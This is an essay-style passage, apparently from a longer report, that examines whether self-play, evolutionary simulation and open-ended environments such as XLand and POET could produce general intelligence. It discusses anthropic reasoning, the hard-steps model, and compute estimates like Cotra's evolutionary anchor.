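The breadth of the tasks mattered a great deal. AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, which combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games, and agents trained on a pool of 200 million did worse. Selecting tasks of suitable difficulty also worked much better than picking them at random. The network's design also mattered, since agents with a simpler kind of memory adapted poorly.

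Even with 25 billion tasks, AdA's training left gaps. In one test that people passed, AdA failed to use one object as a tool to move another. The researchers note that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. An enormous space of tasks can still lack an experience that an agent needs, and someone has to notice the gap.

### Self-play in language models

Language models start with much broader knowledge than the agents in XLand. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether competing at simple games could improve their reasoning. A model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. At the end of each game, the winner received 1 and the loser −1, and training used these rewards to adjust the model.

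The researchers then measured average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They compared self-play with training the model to copy 25,000 games by a stronger model:

| Model | Before | After copying games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
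| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The models improved at mathematics without seeing any mathematical problems during self-play. An analysis of their written reasoning found that, late in training, they worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematical solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of the solutions.

It also mattered that the opponent improved. Training against random moves made the model worse, and training against a fixed language model helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. The self-playing model kept winning about 51% of its games against a version from 16 training steps earlier, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the challenge kept pace with the model. But a model that was cycling through the same strategies or had stopped learning could produce the same figure, so the gains on outside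 tests are much better evidence of improvement.

In ordinary self-play, the model also gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores fell. To prevent this, the researchers compared each result with the average for that game and that side of the board. If the first player averages 0.3 points and the second averages −0.3, a win worth 1 point counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. This keeps the training from rewarding the model's reasoning for an advantage that came from moving first.

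Liu and colleagues describe the method as needing no human supervision, but the models had already learned from human text. The largest gains were in "base" models, which had received less of the training that developers use to make models follow instructions or solve problems. The two models that already had this training gained only 1.4 and 2 points.

Other results in the paper suggest that self-play mostly brought out abilities that the models already had:

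- Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's average from 34.0 to 43.4, so one tiny card game produced nearly all the improvement.
- The whole training run used about 51,000 samples of play, whereas the hide-and-seek agents needed 132 million episodes just to reach their fourth strategy.
- In six games against a stronger model, the base model won 19% on average. Self-play raised this to 60%, but an ordinary instruction-trained model already won 58%.

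The gains are real, and it is useful to know that a model can learn a habit in poker and apply it to algebra. But a newly initialised network wouldn't be able to use numbers or write out an argument, and three-card poker wouldn't teach it to. A direct test would be to train such a network on the same games and then give it the same reasoning tests, which it would almost certainly fail.

### Sutskever's second thoughts

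By November 2025 Sutskever had become much less enthusiastic about old-fashioned self-play. He told Patel that it was "too narrow" and good only for skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy.

He thought the idea had survived in other forms, such as debate, where one model argues against another, and prover–verifier methods, where one model looks for mistakes in another's work. People choose the subject in these methods and use competition to improve the work, so the subject no longer has to arise from the competition.

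Patel had asked why no public proposals showed self-play working with language models. *SPIRAL* had appeared five months earlier, and it complicates Sutskever's answer because training in poker and negotiation improved scores in mathematics. However, the result fits his wider view if the models' broader ability came from the text they were first trained on.

Sutskever also suggested that competition could produce variety. If several agents work on the same problem and can see each other's approaches, each has a reason to try something different. That would help with one of Leibo and colleagues' worries, but only in problems with many worthwhile approaches, unlike rock-paper-scissors, which has only three moves.

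### Are suitable worlds common?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton gave the most optimistic answer in *Reward is enough* (2021). They argued that maximising reward in a rich environment could account for perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that has to get enough food, for instance, needs to see, move, remember and plan. On this view, designers wouldn't need a separate goal for each ability.

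Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single reward score is not enough, because natural and artificial agents often have several goals that can conflict. They argued that combining these goals into one score loses information and may be unsafe. A different difficulty for the survival argument is that training may never find a generally intelligent agent, even in a world where one would collect the most reward, because the changes that help most at first may lead to a narrow skill that is hard to improve on.

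The AI researcher Richard Ngo focused on this problem. He distinguished the "easy paths" hypothesis, that many environments would lead a learning system to general intelligence, from the "hard paths" hypothesis, that few would. He took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because researchers had repeatedly expected a task to require general intelligence and then solved it with a narrow program, as with chess, Go and the video game StarCraft.

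Ngo also imagined giving every animal as many neurons as a human, without added weight or energy use, while leaving the rest of its body unchanged. He expected most species to evolve further skills for their own way of life but never reach science or advanced mathematics, because some live alone, some can't handle complex tools, and some would soon be so successful that more intelligence brought little benefit. If he is right, bigger brains and more competition wouldn't be enough to produce general intelligence without the right surroundings.

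One critic objected that AI research needed better algorithms and more computing power, not more environments, because researchers already had plenty of games that their programs couldn't master. Ngo conceded that the case for a shortage of environments was much weaker for the present than for later decades. But he asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms ten years more advanced.

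Another critic thought that a better-designed network could become generally intelligent from the same text that had trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Ngo doubted that a better design would be enough if predicting text didn't itself require reasoning. But GPT-3 had made him think the environment mattered less than he had supposed, because one simple task had produced such a wide range of abilities.

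Later language models reason far better than GPT-3, but this doesn't clearly favour either side, because developers kept training on text and added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he heard, every company had teams producing new environments for this training. He suspected the teams often took ideas from the tests they wanted their models to pass, which could explain why models do so well on tests and still make elementary mistakes at work.

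GPT-3 is also weak evidence about worlds without people, where agents would have to invent language themselves. An early step towards language may not benefit an agent until another agent can understand it, so language might never develop even in a world that would greatly reward fluent speakers.

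## Does evolution on Earth show that it would work, and at what cost?

Language evolved on Earth where none had existed before. Earth is also the only place where selection is known to have produced general intelligence, so the argument that survival competition could produce it in a simulation depends heavily on one case. If planets like Earth usually produce intelligent life, a simulation that captured enough of Earth's history should usually do so too. But if Earth was extremely lucky, researchers might have to run the simulation an enormous number of times.

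### A biased sample

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. In one, brains can improve in small steps up to human level, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, human-level intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Either way, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, which is known as the observation selection effect.

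Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins evolved. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so if it were extremely hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it here. Its presence on Earth is therefore good evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. We can't reason the same way about our own intelligence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

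### Two ways to reason from being here

Philosophers disagree about what you can infer from the fact that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from the observers in some reference class, such as humans or intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

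Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

| | Before you learn your room number | After you learn it |
|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely as tails |
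| **SIA** | Tails 100 times as likely as heads | Heads and tails equally likely |

With SSA, your existence is no evidence about the coin, because someone exists either way. But being in one of the first ten rooms is evidence for heads, because everyone is in those rooms after heads and only 1% of people are in them after tails. With SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people, and your room number then cancels this advantage.

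Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if the reference class is intelligent beings, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because all intelligent beings come from planets where it evolved, however few those planets are. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is strong evidence that intelligence is common. The universe contains about 10^1000 times more observers like us if intelligence is common than if it is rare, so SIA multiplies the odds that it is common by the same factor, and even evidence of a trillion trillion to one against that hypothesis would make no practical difference.

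SIA still allows intelligence to be quite rare, but not as rare as one planet in 10^1000. If intelligence usually appeared soon after life did, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old, as we do. And if it were very common, aliens might have settled Earth before humans evolved.

Shulman offers an example that makes SIA look reasonable. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the telephone directory if it lands heads and 100 if tails. If your phone rings, the coin probably landed tails. Critics of SIA can accept this and still deny that the same reasoning applies to existing, because people who don't get a call can notice that their phone is silent, whereas nobody can notice not having been created.

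SIA also has consequences that many people reject. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny starting probability to the universe having infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. It seems unwise to base a research programme on such a disputed principle, so the details of Earth's history matter.

### Hard steps

One clue is how long intelligence took to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected ten-billion-year lifetime. If intelligence typically needed much less time than that, we would probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically needed about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence, because biology and stellar physics seem unrelated. Carter concluded that it typically needs far longer than a star lasts. On the rare planets where intelligence does evolve, it has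 to appear before the star makes the planet uninhabitable.

Carter attributed the difficulty to a few "hard steps", necessary changes that would each take longer on average than a planet remains habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error. Suppose there are five locks, with average picking times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and you hear only about people who opened all five within an hour. In those attempts, the three hardest locks take about the same time, usually 0.2 or 0.3 hours each, and so would a lock that normally took a million years. The timing of hard steps is therefore very weak evidence of how hard they were, but it can help estimate how many there were.

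If each of *n* hard steps has a small, constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. On planets that complete them within the habitable lifetime *t*ₕ, step number *m* happens on average at

*m* *t*ₕ/(*n* + 1)

So the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. Later estimates put Earth's remaining habitable time at about one billion years instead of five, which would mean humans appeared about 80% of the way through. With *n* steps, the last one happens on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through, which equals 80% when *n* = 4.

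Planets would vary widely around that average, but Earth's timing still limits the likely number of hard steps. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With hundreds, finishing that early would be practically impossible. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has probably happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If the appearance of humans was the last of four hard steps, the chance that one of the other three also fell within that period is only about 0.4%.

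We can't detect every kind of luck from timing, however. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a rare design can develop into a human-level brain, and the first design to appear prevents others from evolving. Human-level intelligence would then evolve only on the few planets that started with a good design, and it would appear there without unusual delay. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the model doesn't account for this possibility.

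### Was Earth simply not ready?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reply in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Earth scientists can think of several reasons why humans should have appeared much later than expected, though Carter had found it hard to think of one. The best known is a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, so Earth was probably unsuitable for humans for the first 91% of its history.

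Mills and colleagues examine five popular candidates for hard steps:

- the origin of life
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen
- complex cells with a nucleus
- animals with many cells
- *Homo sapiens*

Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason to think they were improbable. But an event can also look unique because the first organisms to succeed took over the available habitats, or changed the planet so that no others could repeat it. Or it may have happened several times, and all but one of the resulting lineages died out.

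The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence that an evolutionary event happened twice could disappear. Plants can photosynthesise because bacteria came to live inside an ancestral cell more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. *Paulinella* acquired similar bacteria separately, about 90–140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three species that have them, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

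Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each change followed once conditions allowed it. They don't claim to have disproved Carter's model. Their argument removes a reason to think intelligence is improbable, but doesn't show that it is likely, since conditions can permit intelligence without guaranteeing it.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a revised model that includes such delays. If Earth spent a total of Δ years in periods when the next step couldn't happen, the average time of the last step becomes

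(*n* *t*ₕ + Δ)/(*n* + 1)

With a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion years, the number of steps that best fits the timing of humans' arrival falls from four to between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates for these steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the appearance of humans. He counts the last as unlikely because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years.

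Telescopes may help settle the disagreement. If photosynthesis of this kind is a hard step, Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly not find another planet with an atmosphere like ours. If there are no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on planets where life has had enough time to evolve. Finding oxygen alone would not be decisive, because it can also form without life.

Designers of a simulation can skip any hard steps in the origin of life, photosynthesis and complex cells by starting with agents that already have simple neural networks. This also skips the two-billion-year wait for oxygen. A hard step in the later evolution of the brain would be a much bigger problem, because the simulation is supposed to repeat that part.

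### Octopuses and crows

Fairly intelligent animals have evolved on several separate branches of the tree of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to the non-human great apes in some tests.

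The observation selection effect guarantees that we will find one intelligent lineage in our past, but not that we will find octopuses and crows. Even with SSA, then, they are real evidence that selection can turn very simple nervous systems into fairly capable brains without astonishing luck. Shulman considers three explanations of how these animals fit with the existence of humans:

- Human-level intelligence also evolves fairly easily from such a start.
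- Getting from the level of a crow or chimpanzee to that of a human is a hard step.
- The worm-like ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and all its descendants inherited this advantage.

The third explanation is difficult to rule out because these lineages aren't fully independent. Eyes have evolved many times in very different forms, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor. All animal intelligence may also depend on some shared inheritance that is equally important but much harder to see. One reader of Shulman and Bostrom's paper proposed another shared cause. Older fossil data suggest that relative brain size on land stagnated until the dinosaurs went extinct. If so, crows, elephants and humans may all owe their intelligence partly to one asteroid. This objection applies less to octopuses.

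Growing larger might also not be enough to turn a crow's brain into a human one. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else.

The fact that only one species has reached human-level intelligence is weaker evidence of a hard step than it seems. Our species now occupies the niche of the dominant tool-user, and every other kind of human is extinct. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives before our species took over. They also cite research that found no higher cognitive ability in humans without a precursor in other animals. Small differences in several abilities could still add up to an improbable combination, which is how Watson sees the human step.

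The animal evidence therefore gives fair support to the idea that a suitable simulation could produce something about as intelligent as a crow. Earth provides only one example of evolution going from there to human-level intelligence, and the selection effect makes it very hard to interpret.

### Simulating every nervous system

Even if evolution produces intelligence reliably, repeating it might require too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much by counting neurons, on the assumption that simulating brains would take up most of the work:

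1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time.
2. Giving each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, makes 10^24 neurons. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
3. Multiplying by 10 to include all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly matter, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.
4. Fitting a billion years of evolution into a one-year run means simulating these neurons a billion times faster than real time, which is equivalent to running 10^34 neurons at normal speed.

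The final number depends on how much detail each neuron needs. In the table below, an operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication:

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for each neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (operations per second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 | 3 × 10^41–3 × 10^42 |
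| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many separate parts per neuron | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 | 4 × 10^50–4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, but their own inputs put the low end at 10^34. The difference affects their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. After a century at that rate, the supercomputer's speed would reach about 10^31, just enough for the published low end but 1,000 times too slow for the corrected one.

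### Cotra's evolutionary anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate for a draft report on when AI might transform society. It has become the standard evolutionary anchor, an estimate of the computation needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence that serves as an upper bound on the cost of building it. She assumed that the typical animal in our ancestry was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm:

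10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second each = 10^25 operations per second

10^25 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

The 10^16 seconds represent the roughly 600 million years since the first neurons. That is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, and using that figure would double the answer. This hardly matters when the other inputs could be wrong by factors of 1,000.

Shulman and Bostrom's figure for very simple neurons is about 3,000 times as large as Cotra's because they assume about 30 times as many neurons, about 30 times as many operations per second for each neuron, and a simulated period about three times as long. A well-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figures imply about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, each running at about 33 operations per second.

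Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast, alongside others based on quantities such as the computation in a human lifetime. Many readers have still found it persuasive as an upper limit, since repeating everything that evolution did ought to work. The observation selection effect weakens this reasoning. The anchor covers the computation for only one Earth, and if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in 1,000, researchers should expect to need about 1,000 attempts, or 10^44 operations.

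In the draft review *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt instead estimated how much energy Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into operations at the efficiency of a human body or brain, which gave upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 operations. These figures must depend heavily on other choices in the model, because a human brain uses about 20 watts and, in Cotra's estimate, performs 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, all the sunlight reaching Earth over 10^16 seconds could power roughly 10^47 operations, far more than either bound.

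### What a designer could save

Natural selection was not trying to produce intelligence, so a designer who was could avoid much of the work. Shulman and Bostrom suggest several savings:

- Computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to evolve the chemistry that powers cells.
- A designer can select directly for intelligence. In nature a better brain may use too much energy or take too long to mature to be worth having.
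- Designers can make the world less deadly. Learning brings little benefit to an animal that is about to die.
- They can set tests that become harder gradually, and intervene when a population gets stuck.
- They can leave out contests that have little to do with intelligence, such as those between immune systems and parasites.
- A program can avoid repeating mutations that have always been fatal, and can use what it learns from one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones.
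- A short test may reveal an agent's ability without simulating its whole life.

The last saving could reduce the work about 200,000-fold if an hour's test were as informative as 25 years of life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, might save even more. It calculates how to adjust every connection at once instead of trying random changes, and one commentator thought this might reduce the work by a factor of 10^10.

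Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether all this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they doubted that it would be enough to make repeating evolution practical. In Cotra's forecast, the computation needed halves every two years and can fall by about five orders of magnitude in total, to 10^36 operations.

Only some of these savings are compatible with the survival argument. Selecting for performance on an intelligence test instead of survival would give up endogenous fitness, and using gradient descent would replace selection with a learning algorithm that people invented. Skipping the chemistry and using simpler neurons wouldn't weaken the argument, but Cotra's low figure per neuron already includes some of that saving.

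### Neurons without a world

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra's anchor counts neurons but not the environment they respond to. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches, so anyone repeating evolution would have to simulate the environment too. Even a program learning Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network.

Sempere wasn't sure how much computation simulating the environment would add. His examples ranged from the video game *Minecraft*, which needs about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, to a whole planet, for which he cited a £1.2 billion atmosphere-modelling supercomputer that performs 6 × 10^16. Both figures are tiny compared with the anchor's 10^25 operations per second for brains, but a weather model doesn't have to represent every leaf and grain of sand that an animal might touch.

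One reply was that simulating a detailed environment would add relatively little to the anchor's total computation. An extra 4 × 10^24 operations per second for the environment would raise the total by only 40%. Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square of 10 by 10 metres would get about 8 × 10^11 operations per second, more than enough to run *Minecraft*. The total could be much smaller if the simulation covered only the places where agents were.

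The same budget, divided among the animals, would give each of the 10^21 nematodes only 4,000 operations per second for everything it sensed and touched. Giving each one 10^11 would raise the total for the whole run to about 10^48 operations. Sempere also pointed out that objects and animals move between squares, so the computers would constantly have to exchange information. Even if the total number of operations is feasible, the run may take too long if the computers have to keep waiting for each other.

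In her report, Cotra had noted that game-playing agents used roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she thought some abstract mathematical worlds might be rich but need very little computation to run. She expected, but wasn't certain, that the agents would still use most of the computation. Others replied that evolving intelligence might require playing simple games for an enormously long time rather than simulating a detailed planet. Shulman and Bostrom likewise doubted that the world most like nature would be the best one for evolving intelligence.

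These replies work better for AI in general than for survival competition. Survival competition needs a shared, lasting world, so its designers can't substitute a set of mathematical problems. Better learning algorithms may also not reduce the computation needed to simulate the world, so the world's share of the total could grow over time. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to develop Sempere's objection, but found it hard to make progress and turned to other criticisms. Until someone works out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, nobody can say whether the environment would add 40% to the anchor or multiply it by ten million.

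Putting agents into robots in the real world is not a practical way to avoid the computation a simulation needs. Shulman and Bostrom note that robots would have to live in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

### Could computers catch up?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that the largest training run it knew of in September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's anchor is 2 × 10^14 times as large. If the biggest runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach that size in about 20 years. Starting from a newer run, even one ten times larger, would shorten this by less than a year and a half.

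But such growth depends mostly on increased spending, which can't continue for that long. At the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper over two decades. The remaining factor of 2 × 10^11 would have to come from larger budgets or longer runs. Even if the 2025 run had cost only $100 million, a run large enough to close the gap would then cost $2 × 10^19, or roughly 200,000 years of the world's current economic output. Cheaper computing alone would take nearly a century to close the gap.

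Making the method more efficient therefore matters much more than growth in computing. Saving Cotra's five orders of magnitude would reduce the gap to a factor of 2 × 10^9, still far beyond any realistic budget. Saving ten would reduce it to 20,000, which might be within reach in a few decades. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the whole of evolution to 10^16 operations, which a good graphics card can perform in minutes. Researchers have run evolutionary simulations for much longer than that without producing anything close to general intelligence, so the worlds and methods they have tried evidently don't save that much.

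## How much human design do the working systems contain?

Nobody has the computing power to repeat evolution in full, so researchers supply some of what natural selection had to produce on Earth. The table lists what they supplied in seven systems from earlier sections. The two soups are the Z80 experiments of Cicala and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues. The grid ecology is the world of water, energy and biomass that Bejjani and colleagues built. The table has no column for human data, the fifth kind of shortcut, because none of the seven systems used any.

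| System | Rules of the world | Reproduction | Network and learning | Rewards and tasks | Most advanced result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup with stealing | A real processor's instructions plus STEAL; a steady energy supply | General-purpose copying instructions | None | None in the main experiments | Programs copy themselves and seldom steal |
| Soup with arithmetic | A real processor's instructions; 32 linked grids | General-purpose copying instructions | None | 32 polynomials; correct programs interact more often | Programs evaluate one fixed polynomial |
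| Avida | A small instruction set | A hand-written program that copies itself | None | Extra speed for nine logic functions | Programs compare two strings of bits |
| Grid ecology | Three resources, nine actions | A "reproduce" action | A fixed network with senses but no memory or learning | None | Agents forage inland, return to water and attack each other |
| JaxLife | Energy, messages, programmable robots | A "reproduce" action; restarts after extinction | A fixed network with memory | None | Agents and robots make stripes of land fertile |
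| Hide-and-seek | Physics, boxes, ramps, locks | Agents don't reproduce | A network and a reinforcement learning algorithm | A team score; time to prepare | Agents use objects in six strategies but gain little on new tasks |
| XLand | Physics, movable objects | Agents don't reproduce | A network and a reinforcement learning algorithm | Generated games, a filter for difficulty, a reward for reaching goals | The agent scores in every unfamiliar test game that people can solve |

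Broad ability appears only in the last row, where the designers supplied a learning algorithm, a reward and a huge range of tasks. The grid ecology and JaxLife had no human-written reward, and their agents mostly evolved ways of getting food. In Avida and the arithmetic soup, rewards for particular calculations produced programs that could do those calculations and little else.

But the systems differ in the kind of design people supplied as well as the amount. Hide-and-seek, like XLand, had a reward and a learning algorithm, so XLand's range of tasks may account for much of its advantage. The soups had no built-in reproduction, but they ran on a processor that engineers had spent years designing. Someone who counted the processor as a large shortcut would order the rows differently.

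### Why seven systems don't make a law

These seven systems aren't a fair sample, since researchers tend to publish simulations in which something interesting happened. The entries in the last column aren't on a common scale either. XLand's designers tested their agent on unfamiliar games, while nobody gave the agents in the grid ecology or JaxLife a similar test.

The systems also differ in how much experience their agents had. Lu and colleagues ran JaxLife for 65,536 steps on one graphics processor, so its 128 agents had at most 8.4 million steps of experience in total. XLand's final agent trained for about 200 billion steps, about 24,000 times as many. With the same amount of experience, JaxLife's agents might have done much more.

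The amount of experience can't be the whole explanation. Bejjani and colleagues' largest populations had more than 60,000 agents and their runs lasted two million steps, which allows for about 120 billion steps of experience, close to XLand's figure. But their agents had tiny networks whose weights changed only at birth, whereas XLand's learning algorithm could use what happened at every step.

Comparisons within one system are better evidence, because researchers can remove one shortcut and leave the rest alone. Avida's rewards for simpler functions, XLand's difficulty filter and ready-made copying in the arithmetic soup all clearly improved results. But not every shortcut helps. The obvious order of tasks worked poorly in the arithmetic soup.

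### Turing's experimenter

Alan Turing thought an experimenter could do better than natural selection. In 1950 he estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He wanted a quicker way, so he proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it.

Turing compared the search for a good child program with evolution. The structure of the child program corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the program are mutations, and the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection. He expected this search to be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages. An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably also think of a change that would correct it, whereas evolution relies on random mutations.

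Turing also pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted the machine to accept instructions in some language as well. Survival provides even less information, because an agent dies only once and its death doesn't show which part of its behaviour caused it.

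### Learning everything that can be learned

Turing's experimenter improves the learner by hand. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes leaving as much of that work as possible to an "AI-generating algorithm" that starts simple and builds up to general intelligence.

He contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one and then combine them. He lists nearly 60 possible parts, such as attention, memory and planning, and says the list is partial. The successful combinations he mentions used around six to thirteen parts. A part that works well with some others may work badly with the rest, so each new part makes them all harder to combine.

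Clune's alternative has three "pillars":

- an algorithm that finds the architecture of the neural network
- an algorithm that finds the learning algorithm, which researchers call meta-learning
- an algorithm that generates the environments to learn in

Together these would remove many of the shortcuts in the table, although Clune accepts that researchers might still have to supply some basic materials, such as the types of artificial neuron. He doesn't require survival competition, so an AI-generating algorithm could use designed scores and gradient descent throughout.

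Clune gives two main reasons to expect success. The first is that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. Computer vision researchers used to write the features that a program looked for, such as edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. The second is that evolution has already produced human minds, which makes this "the only approach that we are certain can work", though the observation selection effect weakens this reason. Clune thinks his approach is more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he is highly uncertain.

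### How POET makes its own problems

Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and the least studied. He had helped to take a first step towards it with POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested on simulated two-legged walkers. Each walker has a neural network and its own obstacle course. The system works roughly as follows:

1. It starts with one walker on flat ground.
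2. It trains each walker on its own course. To do this, it tests many slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.
3. When a walker does well enough, the system makes altered copies of its course, perhaps with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground.
4. It rejects new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those that differ most from earlier courses.
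5. Each course that passes gets a walker of its own, copied from an existing one.
6. From time to time, the system tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
7. The system returns to step 2, retiring old courses when there are too many.

The rule in step 4 improves on an earlier method that evolved mazes together with programs to solve them. That method kept a maze only if some program could already solve it, so it discarded even mazes that were only slightly too hard. POET can keep a course that no walker can finish yet, if one seems likely to learn it.

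The exchanges in step 6 turned out to be essential. In one run, the first walker learned to shuffle over flat ground with one knee down. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up and jump. Because of this training on a harder course, the copy was better than the original when it later returned to the flat course, where the original was still stuck in its shuffle.

Walkers trained from scratch on POET's difficult courses couldn't complete them. Wang and colleagues also tried building up to the same courses gradually, by a direct path, but walkers still failed on many of them. In the arithmetic soup, isolated niches similarly failed where linked ones succeeded. In both cases the useful intermediate steps were hard to predict.

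Wang and colleagues also object directly to premise 3. In most competitive training, the task stays the same while the opponent changes. They argue that no amount of practice at beating rivals at Go, or at pushing them off a pedestal, will produce an agent that can write poetry or invent mathematics. That would require the surroundings to change as well. Unlike a fixed game, an ecology in which agents reshape the land and each other's food supply might meet this objection.

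POET still contains a lot of human design. People chose the walker's body, the score for making progress and the kinds of obstacle, so POET could produce harder obstacle courses for ever without setting a problem that required language. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, was meant to widen the range of courses. It reports that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

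### A reward for surviving genes

Another proposal, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* by João Abrantes and colleagues, keeps the goal of natural selection but replaces the process with reinforcement learning. It rewards each agent for the survival of its genes, so that the agent can learn during its own life what selection would otherwise take generations to find.

The reward depends on a measure of kinship. If agents *i* and *j* each have *N* genes, their kinship is the fraction that match:

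*k*(*i*, *j*) = (number of matching genes)/*N*

At each step that agent *i* survives, it receives the sum of its kinship with every living agent, including itself:

*r*(*i*) = Σ *k*(*i*, *j*)

When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that live on. If *T* is the first step after its death, this is

Σ γ^(*t* − *T*) Σ *k*(*i*, *j*)

where the first sum runs over all steps *t* from *T* onwards, the second over the agents alive at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor.

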